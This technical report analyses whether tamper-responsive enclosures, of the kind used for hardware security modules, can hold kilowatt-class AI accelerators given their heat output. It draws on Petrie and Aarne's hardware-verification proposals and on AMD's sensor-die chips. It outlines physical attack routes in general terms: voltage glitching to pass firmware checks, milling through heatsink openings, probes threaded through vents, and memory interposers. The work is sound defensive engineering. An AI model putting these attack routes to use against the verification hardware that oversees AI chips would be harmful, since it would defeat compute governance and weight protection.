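# Tamper-responsive enclosures for kilowatt-class AI accelerators

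## What a tamper-responsive enclosure does, and how much heat an AI accelerator gives off

A tamper-responsive enclosure is a sealed shell with sensors in its walls. When the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure immediately erases the cryptographic keys it holds or, in some designs, destroys the hardware. It usually contains a hardware security module (HSM), a small computer that stores keys and uses them without ever releasing them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that engineers have protected cryptographic processors this way for decades. They are among those who now want to do the same for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models.

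Heat makes it difficult to put an AI accelerator in a tamper-responsive enclosure. An HSM built as a plug-in card and powered from its PCI Express slot gives off at most 75 W, the most the slot can supply. A single AI accelerator now gives off well over a kilowatt, and a rack of them gives off more than 200 kW.

### How the enclosure works

The sensors monitor a closed surface called the protected boundary, and designers treat everything inside it as safe from physical access. This surface is covered by a security mesh, a dense pattern of fine conducting traces, often one long line folded back and forth. A drill bit or blade that goes through the wall has to cut a trace, short two traces together or push traces out of place, and each of these changes the mesh's electrical properties.

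A monitoring circuit measures those properties continuously. Some designs track the mesh's resistance and others its capacitance. The circuit has to be inside the boundary, because an attacker who could reach it from outside could feed it normal readings. For subtler attacks, Petrie and Aarne list further sensors that detect radiation, laser light, supply-voltage glitches, and temperature and its rate of change. Temperature matters partly because a very cold memory chip keeps its contents for a while after losing power, so an attacker might freeze the module before cutting in.

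The mesh and its monitoring circuit need power at all times, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the device and open it undetected. A battery keeps them running in storage, in transit and during power cuts. Designers often keep the most important key in memory that loses its contents without power, so the device can respond to an attack simply by cutting the supply to that memory. A flat battery therefore erases the key just as an attack would. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) reports that relying on a battery shortens the device's life and makes it more sensitive to its surroundings.

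An enclosure can do without the battery by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a kind of fingerprint that arises from small manufacturing variations. The circuit measures the capacitances across the mesh at start-up and derives a key from them. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the circuit derives the wrong key and cannot decrypt the data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring the idea for AI chips because it also protects a device that is switched off. Petrie and Aarne are more guarded, because deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensing responds in closer to a millisecond. They also note that losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator needs the encrypted data, such as its firmware, to run. An attacker who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer,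 could use it on every device.

The response to detected tampering depends on what the owner of the secret fears. An HSM typically overwrites its keys, but the response can also be reversible. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes Luna HSMs that lock after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the device. For accelerators, Petrie and Aarne consider harsher measures. A bank of capacitors could discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits, which would suit a retrofit. Antifuses, which are one-time switches scattered through the silicon, could close permanently, but the chip designer would have to build them in from the start. Their most experimental option is a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot and fast, on the chip's surface.

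A tamper-responsive enclosure acts as soon as its sensors detect an intrusion, whereas a tamper-evident enclosure only records the intrusion for a later inspector to find.

HSMs are measured against FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules with four levels. Utimaco (2021), which makes HSMs, lists the physical requirements of the older version, FIPS 140-2: locks or tamper evidence at Level 2, detection and response on covers and doors at Level 3, and a complete detection and response envelope at Level 4. The current version, FIPS 140-3, keeps the Level 4 envelope requirement, and AMD's *Physical Security* adds that a Level 4 module must also resist deliberately induced faults and protect itself when pushed outside its normal operating conditions. A Level 4 certificate therefore covers the whole envelope, the erasure of secrets on a breach, and attacks that use heat, cold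 or abnormal voltages.

The top rating does not certify that an enclosure would withstand a well-funded state laboratory. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating and knew of no public break of any of them. They still thought nation-state attackers could likely compromise the best current enclosures, though they found the cost per device hard to estimate.

### The accelerator, the tray and the rack

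An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, mounted together with stacks of fast memory. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. Operators buy them in two main forms, a server with eight GPUs or a rack that works as a single machine. NVIDIA calls its rack the NVL72, after its 72 GPUs.

An NVL72 rack holds drawer-like trays. For its version, Lenovo lists 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays that carry traffic between the GPUs, and 6 or 8 power shelves. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs). A metal bar at the back distributes direct current to the trays, and a cartridge of cables links the GPUs. Coolant flows through channels in cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips. Shrivastava reports in *What is Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI computing system* that the newest rack weighs close to two tonnes.

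Power per chip has risen steeply. The Hopper-generation H100 drew 700 W, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power*. For the next generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA's datasheet (2025) lists a maximum of 1,000 W in eight-GPU servers and 1,200 W in GB200 racks, so the 1,200 W often quoted for the B200 is a maximum that applies only in some systems. The revised Blackwell chips in GB300 racks draw up to 1,400 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026).

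The maximum power of the GPU in the following generation, Rubin, is less certain. NVIDIA's specification tables don't list it, but a performance comparison in the company's June 2026 datasheet assumes 1,800 W. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives an unofficial final rating of 2,300 W from KeyBanc analysts, and a projection of about 1,700 W for AMD's competing MI455X.

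Rack power has risen with it. NVIDIA's guide to the GB200 rack gives about 120 kW. Lenovo rates the GB300 rack at 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW. NVIDIA uses 227 kW for the Vera Rubin NVL72 at MaxP, its highest power setting, and the server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling for the same figure in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. According to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026), Supermicro has begun shipping these racks with a cooling system that can handle up to 360 kW per rack.

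A designer can put the protected boundary around a chip, a tray, a rack or something larger, and that choice determines how much heat has to get out. The table's figures for four and 72 GPUs are the heat output of one GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs, and they exclude the CPUs, switches and power conversion.

| Boundary around | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
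| One GPU | 1.2 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.8 to 2.3 kW |
| The four GPUs of a compute tray | 4.8 kW | 5.6 kW | 7.2 to 9.2 kW |
| All 72 GPUs | 86 kW | 101 kW | 130 to 166 kW |
| The whole rack | about 120 kW | about 135 kW | 227 kW |

GPUs account for 72 to 75% of the power in the two Blackwell racks. In a Vera Rubin rack, they would account for 73% at 2,300 W each, but only 57% at 1,800 W. KeyBanc's 2,300 W therefore looks plausible for the highest power setting. The 1,800 W figure may apply to a lower setting, since Hashrate Index lists the same rack at about 190 kW at MaxQ, the setting for the best performance per watt. These inferences assume that NVIDIA divides the power in the new design much as it did in Blackwell, which may not be the case.

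These are all planning figures, and real workloads often use less. In an NVIDIA example reported by Tom's Hardware, a GB300 rack running the DeepSeek-R1 model needed about 1,000 W per GPU and 101 kW in total with no loss of performance. An enclosure must still survive the worst case, and NVIDIA advises operators to size rack cooling for the highest setting.

Nearly all of this power becomes heat, because a processor does no mechanical work and the signals leaving through its data cables carry away only a tiny part of the energy. If the heat is not removed as fast as it is produced, the temperature climbs. A kilogram of copper absorbing 1,200 W and losing none of it warms by about 3 °C every second.

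Air cooling still works for eight-GPU Blackwell servers, but the servers are bulky. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Young, 2025) lists the air-cooled DGX B300 at about 14.5 kW in a chassis ten rack units (about 44 cm) high. The eight-GPU Rubin server fits about 24 kW into two rack units, and 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* lists liquid cooling as required. The GB300 rack sheds 90% of its heat to liquid and 10% to air. The Vera Rubin rack sheds all of its heat to liquid, its trays have no fans, and its coolant can enter at up to 45 °C.

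### Who wants such enclosures, and why

The most ambitious plans come from people working on verification, which would let an AI developer prove to a regulator or a rival state how its chips have and have not been used. In work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne propose placing a small auditable processor beside each accelerator. It would check the workload against agreed rules, such as a cap on the computation used in one training run, and sign a certificate. An attacker with physical access could bypass the processor or steal its signing key, so the scheme also needs a secure enclosure.

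A bank's HSM sits in the bank's own building and guards against intruders. In a verification scheme, however, the suspect may be the owner of the data centre, who has the hardware in hand, plenty of time, and spare units to practise on. Petrie and Aarne accept that tamper-evident enclosures would be enough for claims about the past, because an owner who opened many devices would probably get caught. But an owner who has decided to break a treaty openly does not care about leaving traces, so a promise about the future has force only if the enclosure kills the accelerator before the attacker disables the checks.

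A second group wants to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. For this purpose the enclosure works much as it does in an HSM. It erases the weights and keys on a breach, so nobody needs to destroy an expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne would also have each accelerator send a regular "all OK" signal, so that operators can investigate any unit that stops sending it before they trust that unit again.

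The chips already have a defence called confidential computing, which runs a workload inside an isolated part of the hardware, encrypts data on its way in and out, and produces a signed statement of what software is running. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin version extends this across all 72 GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them. But the protection depends on secrets in the hardware, which someone with physical possession of the machine can attack directly. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its implementation was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. They also describe one such attack on chips that check their firmware at start-up. The attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the instant the chip verifies the signature, and on a device without countermeasures the check can wrongly pass. Encryption between chips does not prevent this attack,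 but an enclosure that keeps probes away from the supply lines would.

### The argument that the two cannot be combined

Petrie and Aarne think that HSM techniques could carry over to accelerators if engineers can adapt them to the hardware's shape and heat. The opposing argument is that they can't, at least not in a device that is both secure and worth its price. On this view, a sealed wall traps heat, but openings in it let attackers in. A larger enclosure has more room for cooling, but it also has more wall to monitor and costs more. The full argument has seven premises.

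1. **The sensors must surround everything protected.** An attacker will look for the part of the surface that the mesh leaves bare, so coverage of five sides out of six is worth very little.

2. **All the heat must cross the boundary.** The accelerator sits inside and the outside world has to absorb its heat, so between 1.2 and 2.3 kW per GPU must pass through the surface that the sensors cover.

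3. **Sealed sensing layers conduct heat badly.** Meshes usually lie in plastic film and resin, which are poor conductors. Engineers express the obstacle as thermal resistance, the temperature difference needed to push one watt through a layer, in kelvin per watt. At 1,200 W, every hundredth of a kelvin per watt in the heat's path makes the chip 12 °C hotter.

4. **Moving the heat by air or liquid needs openings.** If the heat cannot soak through the wall, a fluid has to carry it out, and the fluid needs a duct or a pipe.

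5. **Openings are attack paths.** Any place where a pipe, duct, power feed or data cable crosses the boundary is a penetration, and a probe or a fibre-optic camera might follow the same route.

6. **Large sensing surfaces are imprecise and prone to false triggers.** A mesh around a tray or a rack is longer and noisier than one around a card, and it has to tolerate vibration, pumps and swings in temperature. A threshold loose enough to ignore them may miss a small hole. A tight one will sooner or later cause a false trigger, a tamper response with no attack behind it, which in the harsher designs destroys working accelerators.

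7. **The result costs too much for the hardware it protects.** The bill of materials, meaning the parts alone, is only the start. Design, assembly, lost repairs and downtime come on top, and a buyer will weigh the total against the price of the accelerators inside.

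## Conducting heat through a sealed security mesh

According to premise 3, sealed sensing layers conduct heat badly. That is true of the wall around a conventional HSM, but it does not hold for every layer that can sense an intrusion. How well a layer conducts depends on its thickness, its area and its material, which engineers combine in one formula:

R = t / (k × A)

Here R is the thermal resistance in K/W, t is the thickness in metres, A is the area in square metres, and k is the thermal conductivity in W/mK. Copper has a k of about 400, and most plastics about 0.2. Multiplying R by the power flowing through the layer gives the temperature difference across it. The resistances of stacked layers add up, so a designer has one resistance allowance for the whole path from the transistors to the outside air or coolant, and each layer uses up some of it.

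### Why a conventional HSM can shed only tens of watts

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) explains why the wall of a conventional HSM is about a centimetre thick. Manufacturers put the mesh on a plastic foil and wrap it around the module. They find it difficult to make a mesh that follows an uneven surface, so the foil has to clear the tallest component on the board, which leaves a gap of a few millimetres above the processor. They then embed the mesh in several millimetres of epoxy resin to stop an attacker from peeling it off intact.

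All the heat has to pass through that centimetre. An air duct or a heat pipe (a sealed metal tube that moves heat by evaporating and condensing a liquid) would pierce the protected boundary. Götte and Scheuermann think only complex and costly siphon-like constructions could get around this, and they report that commercial modules rely on conduction alone.

A layer of thermally conductive epoxy 5 mm thick and 5 cm on a side, with a conductivity of 1 W/mK, has a thermal resistance of 0.005 / (1 × 0.0025) = 2 K/W. If the chip can run 60 K hotter than the surrounding air, the layer can pass 60 / 2 = 30 W. A good CPU heatsink with its fan running has a resistance of about 0.1 K/W from the transistors to the air, so it could remove about 600 W at the same temperature difference.

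The 30 W estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Ordinary epoxy conducts about a fifth as well as the filled kind used in the estimate, which would cut the figure to about 6 W, and the real wall is thicker than 5 mm. But 25 square centimetres is a small area. With the same epoxy and the same 60 K difference, a module could shed the full 75 W of a PCI Express slot through about 63 square centimetres, much less than the face of a typical plug-in card. So 30 W only illustrates the problem, and some HSMs probably do better.

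Götte and Scheuermann also have an interest in the result, since they are proposing a rival design in which the mesh spins at high speed. To support their case, they note that Thales reports 20,000 digital signatures a second for one of its top Luna HSMs, while a laptop processor reached 36,000 on a single core drawing 2 W. That comparison is weak evidence about heat. A 30 W module could run fifteen such cores, so something else must limit the Luna, perhaps an older processor or more cautious code. The 2 K/W figure doesn't depend on the comparison, because it follows directly from the formula.

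### The same wall around an accelerator

The calculation below is this report's own extension of Götte and Scheuermann's estimate to AI accelerators. It uses the same epoxy and the same 60 K.

At 1,200 W, a 2 K/W epoxy layer would need a temperature difference of 2,400 K, and copper melts at 1,085 °C. To stay within 60 K, the entire path from the transistors to the outside must have a resistance of at most 60 / 1,200 = 0.05 K/W. Even if every other layer conducted perfectly, the epoxy would need an area of 0.005 m / (1 W/(m·K) × 0.05 K/W) = 0.1 square metres per chip, a square about 32 cm on a side. At the 2,300 W that analysts have reported for Rubin, the area grows to 0.19 square metres.

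Liquid cooling does not increase the allowance much. With coolant at 45 °C, the Vera Rubin rack's limit, a chip 60 K hotter would be at 105 °C, about the maximum for most processors.

The server lid is the obvious large surface, but eight chips would have to share it. A lid 45 cm wide and 90 cm deep has an area of about 0.4 square metres, and eight chips at 1,200 W give off 9,600 W. Five millimetres of the conductive epoxy across the whole lid has a resistance of 0.0125 K/W, so the temperature drop across it would be 120 K, twice the allowance. Using the floor of the server as well would reduce the drop to 60 K, leaving none of the allowance for the rest of the heat path. A 1 mm layer across the lid would have a drop of only 24 K, but an attacker would have much less resin to dig through.

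All these figures assume that the heat arrives evenly over the lid, but it comes from eight chips, each the size of a large postage stamp. If a copper plate 1 cm thick spread each chip's heat over an eighth of the lid, the temperature would drop by roughly 75 K between the edge of the chip and the edge of its patch, which is more than the whole temperature allowance. A plate covering the lid would also weigh about 36 kg.

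Circulating air or liquid inside the sealed box could spread the heat more evenly across all the walls. The ten-unit chassis of the air-cooled DGX B300 has a surface of about 2 square metres. If its 14.5 kW reached all of that surface evenly, the temperature drop across 5 mm of epoxy would be only 36 K. That leaves 24 K for everything else, or about 0.02 K/W for a 1,200 W chip, and a good CPU cooler alone has five times that resistance. The denser eight-GPU Rubin server dissipates about 24 kW in two rack units, which have a surface of about 1 square metre, so the drop across the same epoxy would be about 114 K.

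### A metal path through the mesh

If the heat can't get through the resin, the designer can leave a hole in the mesh and fill it with metal. Klum, Fairchild and colleagues (2015) patented such a device in *Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background*. A sensing layer covers the sensitive components on a circuit board, with an opening above the hottest chip. Part of a heatsink reaches through the opening and presses on the chip, while the fins stay outside. The sensing layer can be a capacitive sensor, or an impedance sensor made from Kapton, a brand of polyimide film.

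The opening is about as large as the chip's face and at most 5 mm above it, so the metal fills most of the space a tool would need. If someone lifts the cover, a pressure switch or light sensor detects that it has separated from the board, and the security circuit cuts power to the memory that holds the keys.

A copper plug through an opening in the mesh conducts heat well. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, a plug 5 mm long has a thermal resistance of about 0.016 K/W, so the temperature drop across it at 1,200 W would be 19 K. The drop shrinks as the opening moves closer to the chip. Resin with the same dimensions would need a drop of 7,500 K to carry the same heat.

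The security of the opening is harder to judge. In their patent, Klum and colleagues describe it as small enough to make access difficult or impossible, but they report no attack tests. The opening has to be larger for a larger chip, and they describe no sensor in the metal that fills it. An attacker who left the cover in place and milled away the copper from outside would expose the back of the chip. The pressure switch would stay closed as long as the cover did not move, and the attacker could work in the dark to avoid the light sensor. Vibration or a drop in the chip's temperature might still reveal the attack, but Klum and colleagues do not rely on sensors for either to defend the opening.

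### A thin sensing layer between the chip and the cold plate

A sensor could cover that window if it were thin and conducted heat well. Heat would pass through it from the back of the chip to the cold plate, so its material would matter far more than it does in a large wall.

The table gives the temperature difference needed to drive 1,200 W of heat through various layers, each with an area of 8 square centimetres. That is close to the area of the largest die (a single piece of silicon) that chipmakers can print in one exposure. The conductivities are typical textbook values.

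| Layer | Thickness | Conductivity (W/mK) | Temperature difference at 1,200 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyimide film | 0.2 mm | 0.12 to 0.2 | 1,500 to 2,500 K |
| Polyimide film, very thin | 0.025 mm | 0.12 to 0.2 | 190 to 310 K |
| Polyimide with ceramic filler | 0.2 mm | 0.5 | 600 K |
| Silicon | 0.1 mm | 100 to 150 | 1 to 1.5 K |
| Aluminium nitride, a ceramic | 0.5 mm | 170 | 4 K |
| Polymer glue | 0.01 mm | 0.2 | 75 K |
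| Silicon oxide | 0.005 mm | 1.4 | 5 K |
| Thermal grease | 0.05 mm | 5 | 15 K |
| Indium solder | 0.05 mm | 80 | 1 K |

Polyimide, the usual material for flexible meshes, conducts heat too poorly to use here. Even a film 0.025 mm thick would cause a temperature drop at least three times the 60 K allowance, and keeping the drop below 6 K would require a film thinner than 0.001 mm. Silicon conducts heat roughly a thousand times better, so the drop across a sensor die 0.1 mm thick is 1 or 2 K. The table gives a range because silicon's conductivity falls as it warms.

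The joint between the sensor and the chip matters more for cooling than the sensor's silicon. Glue only 0.01 mm thick would exceed the whole allowance. Chipmakers can instead fuse the two dies through thin layers of silicon oxide, and the sensor die also needs some insulating oxide around its wiring. If the oxide totals 0.005 mm, the sensor and its joint raise the chip's temperature by 6 or 7 K. Operators could offset this by supplying coolant that much cooler or by running the chip at about 10% less power.

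A sensor on a separate tile needs an extra layer of grease or solder. With grease, the total temperature difference rises to about 21 K, a third of the allowance. Solder would bring it back to about 7 K, but an attacker might melt the solder and lift the tile off. The circuit would therefore have to detect the tile's removal.

These figures assume a single die that produces heat evenly. A Blackwell GPU spreads its power over two large dies, which would halve the temperature differences. But chips also have hot spots, and where the heat is three times as intense as the average, the temperature difference across the layer can be up to three times as large.

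The heat may also disturb the sensor's measurements. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that shorting out a 5 mm square in a mesh 10 cm on a side changes the mesh's resistance by about 0.25%. Warming copper by only 0.6 K changes its resistance by the same amount, and a layer on top of a GPU will warm by tens of kelvin whenever a workload starts. The problem is less severe in a small mesh. On an 8 square centimetre layer, the same square is about 3% of the area, so shorting it out changes the resistance by about as much as warming the copper by 8 K.

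The circuit can also compare the mesh with a reference. Klum and colleagues suggest a Wheatstone bridge, which balances resistors against one another so that a change common to all of them cancels out. Temperature effects cancel only if the reference is as warm as the mesh, which is hard to guarantee above a chip with shifting hot spots. A sensor die could include many thermometers and correct for the temperature differences, but it would then have to distinguish a hot spot from an attack within a fraction of a second.

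Premise 3 holds for meshes made of plastic and resin, which cannot conduct a kilowatt through a surface the size of a chip, a lid or a compact server. Sensing layers in silicon or a conductive ceramic can, so the premise is wrong about them. The difficulty with these layers is manufacturing a thin joint and keeping the sensor accurate while it heats up.

### AMD's sensor die

AMD plans to sell chips with a sensor in this position. It announced the Versal TR ("tamper-resistant") family on 12 November 2026, in a press release reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The three chips are versions of its Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, which combines ordinary processors, AI engines and logic that customers can reconfigure. AMD bonds a protection die full of sensors to the main die, covering its entire back. The first samples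 are due in the second half of 2027, and production should begin in the first half of 2028.

The back of the chip needs protecting because manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that near-infrared light passes through silicon, so attackers who remove the lid and grind the exposed silicon thinner can watch the transistors switch or use a laser to cause errors. The metal shields inside ordinary secure chips are on the other side. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) concerns an attack of this type on an older family of reconfigurable chips. AMD says it did not design those chips to withstand such access, and suggests that customers at higher risk consider tamper-responsive enclosures, coatings or potting (filling the space around a chip with resin).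 Potting over the back of a kilowatt chip would bring back the problem of the epoxy wall.

The chip lies face down, so the heatsink normally goes on its back, where the protection die is. Unless AMD cools these parts in an unusual way, their heat must pass through that die. AMD says customers need not compromise on performance, size, weight or power. According to TechRadar, the specification tables list the same logic, AI engines and connections for each part as for its standard counterpart, and the parts fit the same circuit board footprint. But the press release gives no wattage, thermal resistance or maximum temperature, and it does not specify the protection die's thickness or what joins it to the main die.

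Even if the Versal parts run as cool as their standard versions, that would be weak evidence that accelerators could do the same. The Versal parts are embedded chips for products such as defence systems and network equipment, and probably use far less power than a data-centre GPU. A layer that adds 7 K at 1,200 W would add about 0.3 K at 50 W, so AMD could use a much worse joint with barely measurable effect. The parts would show that a chipmaker can build such a sensor into a product it sells in volume.

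Such shields have mostly been custom-made until now. According to TechRadar, the French research institute CEA-Leti presented a backside shield in 2017 with a winding metal trace between layers of polymer. In a 1,200 W accelerator, the polymer would have to be extremely thin. TechRadar also cites researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who wrote in 2024 that detecting attacks from the back works very well but is expensive and requires heavy customization. A standard catalogue part might change the cost, but AMD has so far announced only its own chips, and nobody outside the company can test them until samples arrive.

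It isn't clear how the chips will respond to an attack while they are running. AMD says the protection die detects physical attacks and that the chip will not boot if someone tampers with the die or removes it. Refusing to boot protects secrets that the chip has not yet unlocked, but a running chip already holds its keys and data. To protect them, the circuit would have to immediately erase them or stop the chip, and the press release mentions neither. AMD also refers to a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies without explaining it. TechRadar takes this to mean that each protection die works only with its own main die, so an attacker could not fit a substitute. AMD states that the parts are not tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack.

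### What a sensor on the back of the chip leaves exposed

A sensor on the back of the chip does not protect its other faces or the components beside it. Accelerators contain several pieces of silicon in one package, and the memory stacks next to the processor hold the model weights during operation. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* describes a vulnerability in this kind of arrangement. AMD's larger reconfigurable chips consist of several dies, and the designers treated the links between them as internal. Someone who took the package apart and reached the tiny solder contacts could read the chip's configuration unencrypted. AMD believes that its recommended fix closes the hole, but the vulnerability shows that a sensor over one die is not enough when neighbouring dies exchange secrets. To protect an accelerator, the sensor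 layer would have to cover the memory as well, or the links would need encryption.

The chip also has to receive power, and an attacker can glitch its supply voltage without access to its back. According to TechRadar, researchers at TU Berlin used voltage glitches in 2021 to extract keys from AMD's EPYC server processors. AMD has accordingly given the Versal TR parts better glitch detectors, including a new one that can catch disturbances on two supply lines at the same time. The detectors have to be inside the chip because the backside sensor monitors a different face.

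Attackers can also target hardware outside the package. According to ServeTheHome, AMD plans for attackers who eavesdrop on data lines, tap the wires to memory, or swap network, storage and accelerator cards in systems built on another Versal family. AMD counters them by encrypting the links and memory and checking the software that the chip loads. Encryption can still fail against someone with physical access to the hardware. TechRadar reports that in 2025 researchers broke AMD's confidential computing with Battering RAM, a device costing less than $50 that sits between a server processor and its memory. AMD and Intel both replied that they had not designed these protections to resist physical attacks. An accelerator is less exposed to this attack because its fast memory is inside the package, but the CPUs in the same tray also handle data and may have their memory outside the package.

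For a verification scheme, the location of the processor that checks the rules matters most. If it is on a separate board, the chip's sensor doesn't protect it. Petrie and Aarne note that putting it on the accelerator's own die would make its signals much harder to modify. A sensor layer over that die could then protect both. However, only the manufacturer can add such a processor to the silicon, and the change would be slow. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it might take one to four years to add hardware changes to all leading accelerator designs, and about three to four more before those chips displace the older ones in frontier AI development.

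Petrie and Aarne also think that a chip-level enclosure could be more secure because it gives an attacker less surface to work on, but that a larger enclosure may still be important to keep tools from reaching the chip. In that case, heat would pass easily through the silicon sensor but would still have to cross a second protected boundary further out.

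## Moving cooling air through a protected boundary

A sensor thin enough to fit between a chip and its heatsink still leaves the chip's heat inside any larger enclosure around the server. In an air-cooled machine, fans have to push that heat out. Premise 4, that the fans need openings in the enclosure wall to do this, is correct for air, and the openings are large.

### How much air a server needs

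The heat that a stream of air carries away is

P = ρ × c × V × ΔT

Air flowing through an enclosure removes heat at a rate P = ρcVΔT, where P is in watts, ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg per cubic metre), c is its specific heat (about 1,005 J per kilogram per kelvin), V is the volume of air passing each second, and ΔT is how much the air warms on the way. Removing one kilowatt with a 15 K rise therefore takes 1,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) = 0.055 cubic metres of air a second. At 5 m/s, that flow needs an opening of about 110 square centimetres.

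A 10 kW server needs about 1,100 square centimetres of open area for incoming air. The front of a server eight rack units high measures roughly 36 by 45 cm, or 1,600 square centimetres, so about 70% of it has to be open. The back needs an opening of the same size to let the air out.

NVIDIA's DGX H100, an eight-GPU server of the Hopper generation, fits this estimate well. It is eight rack units high and draws at most 10.2 kW. NVIDIA lists its airflow as 1,105 cubic feet a minute (0.52 cubic metres a second) with the fans at 80%. The formula gives 0.56 cubic metres a second for a 15 K rise. At the listed airflow, the air would warm by about 16 K.

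Data centres have to supply more air than that. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* sets a minimum of 157 cubic feet a minute per kilowatt, about 45% above what the server moves at that fan setting. The difference probably covers air that bypasses the servers. Thinner air at high altitude also carries less heat, and NVIDIA lowers the highest permitted intake temperature from 30 °C near sea level to 20 °C for sites above 5,000 feet.

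Newer servers need vents over a larger share of their front face. The DGX B300 gives off 14.5 kW in ten rack units, so at the same air speed and temperature rise, about 80% of its front would have to be open. The liquid-cooled GB300 rack still releases a tenth of its heat, about 13.5 kW, to air, so a boundary around the rack would need more vent area than a DGX H100 does.

A designer can shrink the openings only so far. Letting the air warm by 30 K instead of 15 K would halve their area, but with intake air at 30 °C, the parts at the back of the server would then sit in air at 60 °C.

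Moving the air faster also reduces the area needed, but it takes more pressure. The pressure a fan needs to push air through an obstacle grows roughly with the square of the flow. AMD's *Inlet Temperature versus Airflow Requirement in Server* shows this for an accelerator card that gives off about 190 W. With intake air at 5 °C, the card needs 12.5 cubic feet a minute at a pressure of 92 pascals (Pa). At 30 °C, it needs 20.8 cubic feet a minute at 254 Pa. The flow rises by a factor of 1.7 and the pressure by a factor of 2.8.

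Air passing through a plain sharp-edged hole loses about 40 Pa of pressure at 5 m/s and 160 Pa at 10 m/s. For a 10 kW server with openings at front and back, the faster speed would take roughly 350 to 600 W of extra fan power in total, assuming fans that are 30 to 50% efficient. Some buyers might accept that in return for openings half the size. Halving the openings again would raise the drop to about 640 Pa per opening and the extra fan power to well over a kilowatt. The fans already work hard. NVIDIA's *Sound Mitigation* rates a DGX H100 at 98.7 decibels with its fans at 80%, and up to 106 is possible.

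The designer can also enlarge the boundary to enclose a whole rack. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* describes a 48-unit rack, 75 cm wide, with four air-cooled eight-GPU B300 servers. If each server gives off as much heat as a DGX B300, the rack needs about 0.64 square metres of opening, or 40% of its front. A single server needs a much larger share of its front open, but the rack gives an attacker four times as much open area to try.

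### What an opening has to prevent

An enclosure has full coverage if no tool can travel from the outside to a protected part without disturbing something that the sensors measure. Coverage must be defined for a particular tool size. A mesh with traces 5 mm apart covers the enclosure against a screwdriver but not against a needle, which attackers do use. Götte and Scheuermann describe HSMs whose enclosure has two halves around a circuit board, where an attacker can push a fine needle through the seam.

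A vent can weaken an enclosure's protection in three ways, and fixing one often does not fix the others. It may leave a straight path for a drill, rigid probe or laser beam. It may leave a gap in the sensing that lets a straight or flexible tool through without changing any measurement. It may also leak radio waves, which can reveal what the chip is computing. Such emissions are a side channel, an unintended physical path by which information leaves or enters a device.

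The table compares four kinds of vent. The pressure drops are estimates from typical handbook coefficients, for one opening with air at 5 m/s.

| Vent | Straight path | Gap in the sensing | Radio leakage | Pressure drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hole | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 Pa |
| Duct with two right-angle bends | No | Yes | Yes | 60 Pa |
| Honeycomb, 3 mm cells, 12 mm deep | Yes, thousands | Yes, for tools thinner than 3 mm | Very little below about 50 GHz | 30 Pa |
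| Metal foam, 2 cm thick, sensed by radio | No | Unknown | Very little at the same frequencies | 150 to 200 Pa flat, 20 to 30 Pa folded |

### Ducts, honeycomb and sensed foam

A duct with right-angle bends stops rigid tools and light. One large duct would take up a lot of depth, but many narrow channels, each with its own bends, can fit into a panel perhaps 10 cm thick with a modest pressure drop. A flexible probe can still follow the bends. Security mesh lining the duct walls would detect someone drilling through them, but not a thin cable sliding down the middle. A curtain of light beams across the duct would detect thicker objects, but dust would gradually block the beams and cause false triggers.

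Bends in an air duct do not stop radio waves. A metal duct blocks only waves longer than roughly twice its width, so a duct as wide as the server passes frequencies above about 300 MHz, including emissions from processors, which run at a gigahertz or more.

A honeycomb vent is a panel of small metal tubes side by side. Air passes through it easily, and designers of electronic equipment use it mainly to block radio signals. A 3 mm cell passes only frequencies above about 58 GHz. Well below that, a signal loses more than 99.9% of its power for every 3 mm it travels down the cell, so the seams around the panel probably leak more than the cells do. But a panel of 1,100 square centimetres has about 15,000 straight holes, each wide enough for a needle or a thin fibre-optic camera. Sensing traces on the cell walls would detect someone cutting the panel, but a 1 mm probe could pass down the middle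 of a cell without touching them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metalized foam that allows no direct line of sight, while a radio system senses the foam's particular geometry. A tool forced through the foam would bend or break some of its struts, changing how the foam reflects radio waves and triggering the enclosure's response. Of the vents considered here, only this one could pass all three tests.

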